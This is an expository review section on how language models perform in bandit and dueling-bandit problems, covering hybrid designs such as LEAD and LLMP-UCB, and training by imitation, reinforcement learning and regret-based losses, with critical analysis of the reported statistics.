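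The model can make these contributions without making the final choice. In the UCB-style method of Berdica and colleagues, a program adds the spread of the model's repeated reward predictions to their average and picks the option with the highest total. *OLIVIA* (2026) also uses LinUCB for the final choice in a language-model agent, on the grounds that prompting alone provides no explicit mechanism for exploration.

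## Systems in which a bandit algorithm keeps control: theorems and trials

In the systems below, a fixed bandit algorithm chooses which arm to play, and a language model suggests arms, predicts their rewards or carries out single steps of the calculation. Bandit algorithms have proven limits on regret, and the hope is that these systems keep those limits even when the model is wrong. Whether they do depends on how the algorithm uses the model's output.

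### Duels without a winner

The most developed theory concerns dueling bandits, where the agent picks two arms and learns only which one won. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, first tested language models playing alone. Each problem has one best arm $b^*$ that beats every other arm more than half of the time. Write $\varepsilon(b^*, a)$ for the probability that $b^*$ beats arm $a$, minus one half. If the agent picks $a_t$ and $a'_t$ in round $t$, its strong regret is

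$$SR = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\varepsilon(b^*, a_t) + \varepsilon(b^*, a'_t)\big],$$

and its weak regret counts only the better of the two arms:

$$WR = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\big\{\varepsilon(b^*, a_t),\ \varepsilon(b^*, a'_t)\big\}.$$

Weak regret suits cases in which a person shown two options takes the better one, while strong regret suits cases in which both options have to be good. In the easier of the two main problems, the best of five arms beats the others with probabilities of 0.71, 0.77, 0.83 and 0.91. A duel between the best arm and the second-best adds 0.21 to strong regret and nothing to weak regret. The only duel that adds nothing to strong regret is the best arm against itself, which gives the agent no information.

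Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, with five runs for each language model and 20 for each of nine dueling-bandit algorithms. The prompt listed the wins for every pair of arms and instructed the model to reason step by step.

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed. GPT-4 Turbo soon included the best arm in nearly all its duels, and its weak regret was lower than that of all nine algorithms. But it kept comparing the same few leading arms instead of settling on the best one, and its strong regret kept growing. A player that always paired the best arm with the second-best would have a weak regret of zero and a strong regret of 0.214 × 2,000 ≈ 429. In one printed reply, GPT-4 Turbo named arm 5 as the likely winner, noted that arm 5 had already met arm 3 many times, and then paired the two again to "confirm its dominance".

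Xia and colleagues attribute part of this to a belief that an arm cannot duel itself. The models gave this answer when asked, although the prompt stated that the best arm dueling itself gives the highest reward. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, settled on the best arm more often than GPT-4 Turbo and had lower strong regret, but the same belief also led it to choose pairs that left the best arm out. In one reply, it identified arm 5 as the best, looked for the arms most likely to beat arm 5, and chose arms 3 and 2.

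The evidence for GPT-4 Turbo's good weak regret is thin. A model that finds the best arm in all five runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 45 per cent, by the same calculation as for GPT-4's ten runs without a failure with five buttons. The researchers also shuffled the arms only once, so the best arm was number 5 in every five-arm problem, and a bias towards the last arm listed would have improved a model's results.

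In harder problems, GPT-4 Turbo still did well in the first rounds but fell behind later. This happened with ten arms and also when the inferior arms formed a cycle, in which arm 1 usually beats arm 2, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1.

A false history did more damage. When the prompt included ten invented wins for each inferior arm over the best one, GPT-4 Turbo kept comparing inferior arms. Its first choices were reasonable given this history, since on the easier problem the best arm would lose ten duels in a row to the second-best only about four times in a million. But it never tested the best arm again, so it got no new results that could correct the false history.

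### How LEAD divides the work

The simplest remedy is to wait until the model first pairs an arm with itself and then play that arm for the rest of the game. Xia and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo. It usually worked, but the arm chosen this way was sometimes an inferior one.

Their own system, LEAD, lets the model nominate arms and makes each nominee win its place. It builds on Interleaved Filter 2 (IF2), a dueling algorithm that first finds the best arm and then plays only that arm:

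1. The program keeps a list of candidate arms and asks the model for two of them.
2. It runs a match between the two, a series of duels that ends when the result is clear or a limit is reached.
3. It matches the winner against each of the other candidates.
4. If the winner beats them all, the program repeats the matches at a stricter standard of proof. An arm that passes is the final choice.
5. If the winner loses a match, the program stops trusting the suggestion and runs one round of IF2. This compares a current leader with every candidate and removes arms that have clearly lost. When a challenger beats the leader, the challenger takes over, and the program also drops the arms that the old leader was ahead of.
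6. The program returns to step 1 with the shorter list.

A result is clear when the range around the observed win rate excludes one half. After $n$ duels the range extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

in each direction, where $\delta$ is the tolerated risk of error. To separate the best arm from the second-best at a typical win rate of 0.71, the program needs about 20 duels with $\delta = 0.4$ and about 240 with the much smaller $\delta$ that IF2 uses.

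### What the theorems say

The first theorem concerns a model playing alone. An attacker may tamper with the prompt up to $\Phi$ times and, whenever the model is about to include the best arm, removes that arm with a fixed probability. Xia and colleagues prove that on some problems the expected regret is at least on the order of $\min(\Phi, T/K)$. If the number of times an attacker may tamper grows in proportion to the length of the game, the attacker can therefore make regret grow in proportion to the length as well.

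The proof assumes that in the worst case the model picks pairs at random even before the attack. With five arms, a random pair leaves out the best arm 60 per cent of the time, so the model would have linear regret even without an attacker. The theorem therefore gives a formal reason not to rely on an unchecked model, but it does not measure how easily an attacker could mislead a competent one. One step also applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. The order of the bound still holds, because over a long game a random player includes the best arm about as often as expected.

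The second theorem is the guarantee for LEAD. It needs three assumptions about the arms. They form a single ranking in which the higher arm usually wins. An arm's advantage over one far below it is at least as large as its advantage over those in between. And that advantage is no larger than the sum of the steps between them. If the model's suggestions include the best arm from round $T_{\text{LLM}}$ onwards, then

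$$\mathbb{E}[WR] \le \min\left\{\tilde O\!\left(T_{\text{LLM}} + \frac{K\log K}{\varepsilon_{1,2}}\right),\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\varepsilon_{1,2}}\right)\right\},$$

where $\varepsilon_{1,2}$ is the best arm's advantage over the second-best. The second limit also applies to strong regret, and it holds whatever the model suggests. It is close to the best that any dueling algorithm can achieve. A bad model therefore costs LEAD little compared with IF2, and a good one can save it most of its weak regret.

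The promised saving is smaller than it looks, because the two limits differ by a factor of $\log T$ and the symbol $\tilde O$ hides powers of $\log T$. In the proof, the first limit contains $\log(K\log T)$, so it still grows with the length of the game, but more slowly than $\log T$. With five arms, going from 2,000 rounds to two million raises $\log(K\log T)$ by 18 per cent and $\log T$ by 91 per cent.

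The conditions would also be hard to meet in practice. The longest match that the analysis allows is $(16/\varepsilon_{1,2}^2)\ln(K \ln T)$ duels, which depends on $\varepsilon_{1,2}$, a quantity nobody knows in advance. On the easier problem the limit is about 1,270 duels, well over half of the game. Cyclic preferences violate the ranking assumption, so the rule that drops arms because the old leader was ahead of them is no longer justified.

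A third theorem shows why LEAD has to check suggestions. An algorithm whose weak regret never exceeded $T_{\text{LLM}}$, whichever model it used, would have to adopt every suggestion immediately and keep it. A model that always suggested an inferior arm would then cause linear regret.

### LEAD in practice

Xia and colleagues tested LEAD with GPT-4 Turbo only on the easier problem. They tried three values of $\delta$ and three match limits, and chose $\delta = 0.4$ with at most 50 duels per match. With this setting, LEAD had lower strong regret than the classic algorithms, but with $\delta = 0.1$ its regret was slightly higher. LEAD's advantage therefore depended on tuning, and the chosen setting is far looser than the one the theorem covers.

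The robustness tests went back to the strict $\delta$ of IF2. With the false history in the prompt, LEAD still found the best arm, because new duels decide its matches, not the false ones in the prompt. In a second test, the prompt told the model to minimize its reward. GPT-4 Turbo then recommended inferior arms, but each could waste only a limited number of duels before losing a match. Both LEAD and IF2 settled on the best arm within 2,000 rounds, while the strong regret of GPT-4 Turbo on its own kept rising.

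These results show that the algorithm protects the system from the model's poor suggestions, but they are weaker evidence of what the model adds. The arms are identified only by number, so the first suggestion is a guess, and two arms picked at random from five include the best one 40 per cent of the time. Later suggestions can draw on the record of duels, but so could a simple rule that nominates the two arms with the most wins. The comparison with IF2 does not separate the benefit of the model's judgment from the benefit of having any nominee at all.

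### Letting the model predict the rewards

A model can have more influence if it predicts each arm's reward and an algorithm uses the predictions to choose an arm. Berdica and colleagues describe two such methods from Sun and colleagues (2025). In the first, the program asks the model for one prediction per arm and plays the arm with the highest predicted reward. The randomness in the model's answers replaces the random draws in Thompson sampling.

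The second method uses a regression-based rule, which explores deliberately. In a common rule of this kind, the arm with the highest prediction $\hat y_b$ is the leader, and every other arm $a$ gets the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat y_b - \hat y_a)}.$$

The arm with the highest prediction gets the remaining probability. With predictions of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\gamma = 20$, the first arm is chosen 78 per cent of the time, the second 14 per cent and the third 8 per cent. Raising $\gamma$ reduces exploration. The model only has to predict, and the formula gives every arm a nonzero probability of being chosen.

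According to Berdica and colleagues, Sun's methods are particularly effective when the arms' names carry no meaning. A model that chooses arms directly must then learn everything from the numbers and also decide when to explore. When the names or descriptions are informative, such a model can use them too, and the advantage of separate predictions may disappear.

The film-recommendation tests of Berdica and colleagues fit this pattern. Their UCB-style method, LLMP-UCB, prompts the model several times for each arm's reward at a temperature of 0.6 and uses the spread of the answers as the exploration bonus. A "joint" version requests the values of all arms in a single prompt. The table gives the mean regret over five runs for six ways of generating rewards, of which the first two depend on text and the other four on numbers.

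| Player | Text features | Model as judge | Linear | Piecewise | Polynomial | Sines and exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 10.2 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 181.6 | 351.9 | 23.0 |
| Model chooses directly | 11.5 | 36.0 | 190.0 | 346.6 | 302.7 | 43.7 |
| LLMP-UCB, separate | 17.2 | 40.0 | 54.2 | 150.0 | 378.6 | 23.2 |
| LLMP-UCB, joint | 2.6 | 35.6 | 65.7 | 150.0 | 374.2 | 103.7 |
| Random choice | 27.6 | 130.4 | 256.2 | 297.2 | 568.2 | 297.5 |

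When rewards depended on text, direct choice did better than separate predictions in both cases. It did far worse with linear and piecewise rewards, and with the piecewise ones it did worse than random choice. The polynomial rewards are an exception to Berdica and colleagues' claim that one of their versions always matches or beats direct choice.

The joint version's low regret on text features is the clearest success for a language model here. When a language model is the judge, the joint version's lead over LinUCB is within the variation between runs, and one language model may be able to predict another's ratings easily. LinUCB also did as well as any method on the sines and exponentials, although its formula is linear.

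### Uncertainty that does not shrink

LLMP-UCB explores an arm more when the model's answers about it disagree more. This works only if the disagreement falls as the arm is tried more often. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a related rule on the five-button problem with a gap of 0.2. The rule takes the average of the model's predicted reward and adds a multiple of its variance.

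Part of that variance comes from the randomness of the reward and remains however often the agent presses the button. The rest comes from a lack of data, and to estimate it, the researchers add an imagined example to the prompt, let the model fill in the result, and measure how far the variance falls on average.

In six settings, between 10 and 80 per cent of runs had suffix failures when the bonus was based on the total variance, and none did when it was based only on the reducible part of that variance.

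Much of this follows from the arithmetic. A reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has variance $p(1-p)$. Suppose the best button gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.6, and the bonus is five times the variance. Even a model that knew these probabilities exactly would score the best button at 0.8 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.6 and the others at 0.6 + 5 × 0.24 = 1.8. The rule would therefore choose a worse button, and more data would not change that. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 for the best button and 0.4 for the others, every button has the same variance, so the bonus doesn't affect the ranking and the rule becomes greedy.

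The reducible bonus did not clearly improve on simpler methods. With the smaller of two bonus weights, its average regret per round was 0.05 to 0.09, against 0.09 for UCB. When the model chose directly, using a prompt from work that preceded Jayasekera and colleagues', regret was 0.08 to 0.11, and there were also no suffix failures. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

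### Cheap bandits that read text

A bandit algorithm can also use text without asking a language model for a judgment each round. A text embedding is a list of numbers computed once per text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LinUCB can use this list as its context.

Berdica and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the 77-category bank-question task that Monea and colleagues had used, and on two sets of general questions with 6 and 50 categories. The numerical bandits often matched or beat the language models, especially where the categories were close in meaning, and took far less time per step. The joint version of LLMP-UCB was the slowest method. It was competitive with 6 categories, but with 77 its accuracy fell well below that of direct choice.

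With embeddings of 2 to 16 numbers per text, LinUCB learned quickly but stopped improving at a low accuracy. With 768 numbers, it learned more slowly but reached a higher accuracy. Berdica and colleagues describe embedding length as a control on exploration, but it also changes how many weights LinUCB has to learn. LinUCB fits separate weights for each category, so 77 categories need about 1,200 weights with 16 numbers per text and about 59,000 with 768.

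From these results they derive a two-step test for whether a language model is worth its cost:

1. Judge whether the reward depends on understanding the text beyond general similarity. If so, use a language model. If it depends only on numbers or structure, use a numerical bandit.
2. If the answer is unclear, run LinUCB with embeddings of different lengths. If its accuracy levels off near the language model's at a short or medium length, the language model is not justified.

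The first step is a rule of thumb, as the researchers acknowledge. The second step requires an estimate of the language model's accuracy, so someone has to run that expensive model at least once. The second step also needs feedback for whatever categories LinUCB picks. A labeled data set provides that feedback, but a company's log of past decisions records the result only for the option the company chose.

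### Proposing what to try

Numerical bandit algorithms need a list of arms, and some problems have far too many arms to test, so Harris and Slivkins used language models to shortlist them. The model proposes $K$ candidates, UCB chooses among them for 1,000 rounds, and the score is the average true reward of its choices.

In the film task, each of 943 users is a separate problem with 1,682 films as arms. The researchers filled in missing ratings with a standard statistical method and scaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The table gives the total reward over 1,000 rounds.

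| Source of candidates | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Mistral 7B | 735 | 675 |
| Random films | 570 | 600 |
| One random film per genre | – | 617 |

Both models beat both baselines, but the prompt contained nothing about the user, so the models could not have tailored the list. They probably chose films that most people like. Telling them to ignore popularity made little difference, but that does not rule out this explanation, because a model that ignores popularity can still favor good films. A list of the films with the highest average ratings would have been a harder baseline to beat.

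In the second task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and proposed titles. A title's reward was its similarity to the real title, measured with embeddings. The papers were newer than the model's training data, so it could not have memorized their titles. Across six physics categories, the average reward was 0.70 with one proposed title and 0.74 with five. A method that retrieved five titles from other papers scored 0.43.

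A single candidate title earned most of the reward even though it left UCB nothing to explore, so the task mainly shows that GPT-4o writes good titles. In one category, experimental nuclear physics, the reward fell from 0.79 with two titles to 0.75 with five, because UCB also has to try the weaker ones.

The third task used ten open questions, such as what it means to live a fulfilling life. GPT-4 wrote a contrarian answer to each question, and rewards measured similarity to that answer. For the example above, the answer was that fulfillment comes from embracing discomfort. Candidates from four language models earned rewards of about 0.5 to 0.6, usually highest with three or four candidates. Random points in the embedding space earned less than 0.1.

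The baseline is low simply because it uses random directions in a space with 384 dimensions. The similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{384} \approx 0.05$, and the best of ten would average only about 0.08. Any sensible sentence on the subject would score higher, so the title experiment, which used real titles as its baseline, is stronger evidence that the models' proposals are useful.

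### Thompson sampling in words

The model can also carry out the steps of an algorithm. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, did this with posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several steps. They gave a separate request to the model for each job:

1. Draw one plausible hypothesis about the task from a written description of what is known and uncertain.
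2. Choose the best action as if that hypothesis were true.
3. Update the description after seeing the result.

None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore, and exploration is supposed to come from the draws. In their survey, Chen and colleagues note that such methods are attractive because a formal probability distribution is hard to define when rewards are expressed in language, and a written description can stand in for it.

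On the five-button problem, the initial description gave each button a Beta(1, 1) distribution, and GPT-4o then kept count of successes and failures without further instruction. It also reliably chose the best button in each hypothesis, but it was weaker at drawing the hypotheses. At temperatures up to 1, they often favored whichever button had the most successes, so play was close to greedy. At 1.2, play looked more like Thompson sampling, and regret over 100 rounds was lower than the real algorithm's.

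This is modest evidence of good exploration. The temperature was the best of the four tested, each with 20 runs. Greedy play earns about as much as Thompson sampling in the first 100 rounds of this problem. Arumugam and Griffiths expect linear regret in longer games at the lower temperatures.

A customer-service task shows what happens when the initial description is wrong. The agent has 20 rounds in which to ask questions or suggest solutions, with GPT-4o playing both the customer and the judge. When GPT-4o wrote the list of possible causes, it sometimes left out the true one, and the method could not add it. Even so, no rival method was significantly better. When the researchers ensured the list included the true solution, without marking it, the method did far better than its rivals. Part of that lead comes from the list, which reduced an enormous range of possible solutions to a few.

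Longer records caused a different failure. In a small navigation task where an agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, GPT-4o could not keep the description of all the moves and outcomes up to date. Replacing it with o1-mini, a small reasoning model, reduced regret to about that of the classic algorithm. The same replacement hardly helped one rival method and made another worse, so the gain came from combining a better model with the algorithm. The system made planning errors again when the river was longer.

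### Where a wrong answer goes

The designs differ in how many requests they make and in how much of the original guarantee remains.

| The model's job | Requests to the model | What remains of the guarantee | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate arms (LEAD) | A few per game | Near-optimal regret whatever the model suggests | Cyclic preferences; the gap is unknown |
| Predict rewards (LLMP-UCB) | One per arm and repeat, every round | None unless the predictions and their spread are reliable | Many arms; spread that does not shrink |
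| Propose candidates | One, or one per candidate | UCB's guarantee relative to the best candidate | A good option is missing from the list |
| Carry out posterior sampling | Three per round in a bandit | None unless the draws and updates are accurate | Greedy draws; long records |

For a game with five arms and 2,000 rounds, direct choice takes 2,000 requests and posterior sampling takes 6,000. LLMP-UCB with ten repeats takes 100,000 requests, or 20,000 in the joint version.

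The guarantees differ because the systems handle the language model's errors differently. In LEAD, a bad nominee has to win real duels, so the error ends when it loses. When the model proposes candidates for UCB, the algorithm favors the better ones once it has tried them, although it cannot discover an option that nobody proposed. A wrong prediction or biased draw from the model directly affects which arm the algorithm chooses. If it makes the best arm look poor, the algorithm may stop playing that arm and never collect the rewards that could correct the model.

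## Training models on bandit algorithms and rewards

Letting a bandit algorithm make the choice works around the language model's weaknesses without correcting them. Another approach is to change the model's weights by training it on many bandit games before the test. The model is then no longer playing zero-shot, even if the test game is new to it. Such experiments show what a model can learn about exploration, but not how an off-the-shelf model will choose. Researchers have trained models on UCB's choices, on the rewards of the game, and on regret.

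### Predicting UCB's next choice

Nie and colleagues had UCB play games from BanditBench, their collection of bandit tasks, and recorded each choice together with the history before it. They then trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict the choice from the history, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi\big(a_t^{\text{UCB}} \mid \phi(H_t^{\text{UCB}})\big)\right].$$

Here $H_t^{\text{UCB}}$ is the history of UCB's game up to round $t$, $\phi$ turns it into text, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the arm UCB chose. The loss is 0.11 if this probability is 0.9 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. The training data doesn't include UCB's formula, so the same method would work for any algorithm whose choices someone can record.

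On the ordinary bandit tasks, training on raw histories raised Flash's win rate (the share of comparisons with other players that it clearly won) from 27.7 to 65.6 per cent. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60.0 per cent with its best zero-shot prompt, and UCB reached 90.6 per cent. On the film recommendations, the trained Flash won 25 of 28 comparisons (89.3 per cent) and LinUCB won 27.

The film result depended on including the algorithm's scores in the prompt during both training and play. With raw histories, the trained model won only 28.6 per cent. With the scores, Flash mainly has to learn to add two numbers per film and pick the highest total. Untrained Flash won 46.4 per cent with the same scores, so learning even this simple rule made a large difference.

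On the ordinary tasks, training on raw histories worked better than training on a shorter form of the history, which gave Flash a win rate of only 28.3 per cent. The paper's results table labels this shorter form as algorithm scores, but its text calls it a summarized history. The text is probably correct, because training on scores worked well for the films. Either way, the training did not help, since untrained Flash won more often than this with both scores and summaries.

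Nie and colleagues suggest that raw histories contain richer information, although the summary contains everything that UCB uses. A raw history also shows the sequence of recent choices. One untested explanation is that a model that must answer without writing out any working may find it easier to continue this sequence than to calculate a square root for every arm.

Training on an easy five-arm game gave a win rate of 54.5 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for training on a hard twenty-arm game. Both training sets had 50 games, but the five-arm games lasted 300 rounds and the twenty-arm games 1,000, so the harder set had more than three times as many examples. Half of the test tasks also have twenty arms. Still, training Flash on five arms also helped on hard twenty-arm tasks, which were longer than any game it had trained on. It won 48.4 per cent of the time on these tasks, compared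 with 34.0 per cent for untrained Flash with a summary.

Schmied and colleagues came closer to the algorithm they imitated. They trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 32,000 UCB games of 50 rounds (1.6 million choices), and its regret was about the same as UCB's. Including UCB's calculations in words, rather than only the chosen arm, made little difference. The training set had 32 times as many examples as Nie and colleagues' largest bandit set, and the test games were much shorter, so the two results do not conflict. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) applies the same approach to tasks with a known optimal policy, training the model on that policy's runs written as text.

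### Learning from the model's own rewards

Imitation needs a good algorithm to copy. Schmied and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model plays, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded good results. They trained the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters as follows:

1. The model plays 16 bandit problems, drawn from a pool of 512, for 50 rounds each. In every round it writes brief reasoning and then names an arm.
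2. The program credits each reply with the rewards that came from that round onwards, and subtracts a baseline for what was to be expected. The result, $A$, is positive for replies that did better than expected.
3. An update makes replies with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely, reasoning included.
4. The updated model plays again. The full training takes 30,000 updates.

A reply without a readable arm costs 5 points. The update maximizes the average of

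$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big) - 0.05\,D,$$

where $\rho$ is the reply's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability by more than about 20 per cent at once. $D$ measures how far the model has moved from its original version, and the penalty on it helps to preserve the model's general language ability.

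Training lowered regret for both sizes of model, with 5, 10 and 20 arms. With 10 arms, the smaller model tried only 40 per cent of them before training, and this share rose by 12 points. The share fell during the first 10,000 updates and increased only later, so in a shorter experiment reinforcement learning would have appeared to reduce exploration. Training also weakened the tendency to copy the most frequent earlier choice. When the history contained up to 10 repeats, the share of such choices fell from 70 to 35 per cent, but it stayed high after long series of repeats.

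The model still explored too little, and its regret remained above UCB's. Schmied and colleagues then added a bonus of 1 to the training reward whenever the model tried a new arm. This raised the share of arms tried from about 50 to 70 per cent and brought regret closer to UCB's. The arms' average rewards lay between 0 and 1, so the bonus was at least as large as the difference between any two of them. A player that maximized the training reward would therefore have tried all ten arms, but the model tried only about seven.

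Reasoning was essential to these gains. Without it, the trained 2-billion-parameter model barely matched an untrained one that reasoned. Doubling the limit on each reply from 256 to 512 tokens brought the smaller model level with the trained 9-billion-parameter model. But a single 50-round game can then require about 25,000 tokens, and generating them can take most of the training time.

### Good averages and early commitment

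*When Greedy Wins* compares imitation and reinforcement learning on the same games. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-arm games of 50 rounds, with a summarized history in the prompt. For imitation, the model learned to write out UCB's calculation and then its choice. For reinforcement learning, they tried three rewards:

- the random reward that the arm paid
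- a regret-based reward that depends only on the arms' true means, $(\mu_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{worst}})/(\mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_{\text{worst}})$
- a reward of 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise

The second reward removes luck from the signal by using the chosen arm's mean instead of its actual outcome. If the arms' means are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, choosing the middle arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve with this reward, although it did learn from UCB's choices.

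The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models after training on normally distributed rewards. Each player had 64 test runs of 300 rounds, six times the training length. The last column counts suffix failures from round 150.

| Player | Average reward | Rounds on best arm | Greedy rounds | Suffix failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
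| Trained on arm rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| Trained on regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |

All four trained models earned much more than the untrained one, and two earned slightly more than UCB. But the trained models also stopped choosing the best arm in some runs, which the untrained model never did. The model whose average reward was closest to UCB's, and which chose the best arm in the largest share of rounds, also had the most of these failures.

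The comparison with UCB is weak evidence because the percentages represent very few runs. The model trained to match UCB failed in six of its 64 runs, and UCB failed in three. If their true failure rates were the same, a difference at least this large would occur about half of the time. The untrained model failed in none of its runs, and its difference from the trained model would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if their true rates were the same.

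As in GPT-4's games, average reward hides these failures. The greedy rule earned as much per round as the two models trained on arm rewards and on the regret-based reward, although it abandoned the best arm in a quarter of its runs. Average regret has the same weakness when games are short. Suppose a careful player loses 25 in every 300-round game. A hasty player loses only 10 in 94 per cent of games, but in the other 6 per cent it settles on an arm that is worse by 0.5 and loses 150. The hasty player's average regret is

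$$0.94 \times 10 + 0.06 \times 150 = 18.4,$$

which looks better. After 3,000 rounds, the failed games have cost 1,500 each and the hasty player's average is about 99, even if its other games lose nothing more. The careful player's regret, if it grows with the logarithm of the game's length, is only about 35. A median would hide the problem at either length, because it ignores the worst 6 per cent of games.

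The models' written reasoning shows one way in which early commitment can arise. In 98 per cent of its replies, the model trained to match UCB on normally distributed rewards used a formula close to UCB's but with a different bonus:

$$\text{UCB: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n(a)}} \qquad\qquad \text{model: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n(a)+1)}{n(a)}}$$

UCB's bonus for a neglected arm grows with the round number $t$, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. The model's bonus depends only on the arm's number of plays, $n(a)$, so it stays fixed while the arm is ignored. Suppose the best arm averages 0 over two unlucky tries and another arm averages 0.7. UCB's bonus for the unlucky arm reaches about 0.79 by round 150, enough for UCB to try it again. Under the model's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 and the arm is never played again.

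After training on rewards of 0 and 1, the model used an exploration bonus of $0.5/\sqrt{n(a)}$ instead. This is UCB with a constant in place of the logarithm, a reasonable choice for short games. The rule eventually stops exploring, but training on 50-round games gives the model no incentive to avoid this.

Neither formula fully describes the model's choices. The model often miscalculated the logarithm, and when it departed from its own formula it chose the leading arm, the one with the best average, more than 86 per cent of the time. The training reward encouraged this shortcut because UCB chose the leading arm in 83 per cent of the first 50 rounds, so a model could match most of UCB's choices without learning when to explore.

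### Regret when all losses are visible

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, mainly studied a different problem, in which the player sees what every option would have cost after each round. Exploration is then unnecessary. The difficulty is that costs can change arbitrarily, even in response to the player. In round $t$ the model states a probability for each option, $\pi_t$, and then sees the list of losses, $\ell_t$. Regret compares its total with that of the best single option in hindsight:

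$$\text{Regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle \ell_t, \pi_t\rangle - \min_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a).$$

Without further training, GPT-4 kept regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds on most random and trending sequences. GPT-3.5 and two open models did the same less reliably. GPT-4 sometimes beat the standard algorithms. In 500-round games with summarized histories, GPT-4o's regret on uniformly random losses grew roughly as $T^{0.85}$, compared with $T^{0.6}$ for one of those algorithms. At these rates, a game ten times as long would multiply GPT-4o's regret by about seven and the algorithm's by about four.

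In 20 runs on each of two loss sequences, the researchers could not rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to $T$. In the first sequence, the option with the lower loss alternated from round to round, with some noise added to the losses. In the second, the program set the losses after the model gave its probabilities, assigning 10 to the more likely option and 0 to the other. A player that puts all its probability on one option in each round therefore loses 10 every round, while the better single option in hindsight loses at most 5 per round on average, so the player's regret averages at least 5 per round.

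Unlike in ordinary bandits, summaries hurt GPT-4's performance in one of these tests. When the losses alternated for a while and then settled into a fixed pattern, GPT-4 did very well with the raw history and much worse with the totals. The totals omit the order of events, which is needed to detect a changing pattern.

To train models for such cases, Park and colleagues proposed a loss built from regret itself. Ideally it would be the highest regret on any possible sequence, but that is hard to compute. They instead sample $N$ sequences, measure the model's regret $R_j$ on each, and minimize a weighted average such as

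$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j \cdot R_j^{\,k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j^{\,k}}$$

for positive values of $R_j$. A larger $k$ gives more weight to the worst sequences. With regrets of 2, 4 and 8, the result is 6.0 for $k=1$ and 7.7 for $k=4$, close to the maximum of 8. The training needs no examples of correct choices, because the program can calculate regret from the losses alone.

Park and colleagues prove that minimizing a version of this training loss in a network with a single layer of attention, the mechanism used in language models, produces the follow-the-regularized-leader algorithm. This algorithm favors the option with the lowest total loss so far, but adds a penalty that makes it shift gradually, which limits losses against an opponent that punishes sudden commitment. In experiments, small networks trained this way did well on both of the sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. However, GPT-4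 had lower regret than the trained networks in repeated games with other players.

The inputs and outputs of these networks are numbers, and the study did not train a full language model on the loss. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) likewise uses a single layer, but with a stricter kind of regret, which also measures whether the player would have done better by replacing one option with another every time it chose the first.

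### Training on low-regret runs

A language model's choice comes at the end of a sampled text, so it is difficult to calculate how each weight affects regret and adjust the weights accordingly. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this calculation by having the model play the same problem several times and training it to reproduce the runs with the lowest regret. They then repeat the process with the updated model. The runs include the model's own reasoning, and no bandit algorithm supplies examples.

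They trained three open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on games with three arms and at most 25 rounds. The table gives the highest regret in any test run on ordinary bandits. The last column gives the probability that the trained and untrained models' results would differ by at least as much as the difference observed if training had no effect.

| Model | Rounds | Untrained | Trained | UCB | Probability |
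|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 194.8 | 172.4 | 41.4 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 228.4 | 186.7 | 55.4 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 173.1 | 143.9 | 226.6 | 0.09 |

All three changes are in the right direction, but none is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and combining the three p-values by a standard method gives about 0.13. The highest regret is also an unstable measure, since it depends on a single run. Training did change GPT-4o mini's behavior in a useful way, from choosing all arms about equally throughout to exploring first and then concentrating on fewer arms. The trained model's lead over UCB is hard to interpret, because UCB also did worse than the untrained model on this task, which suggests that UCB's exploration bonus did not suit it.

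The gains were clearer when the models could see every option's reward. Gemma's average regret fell from 28.5 to 12.1 on one type of 50-round sequence, but only from 20.6 to 20.5 on another.

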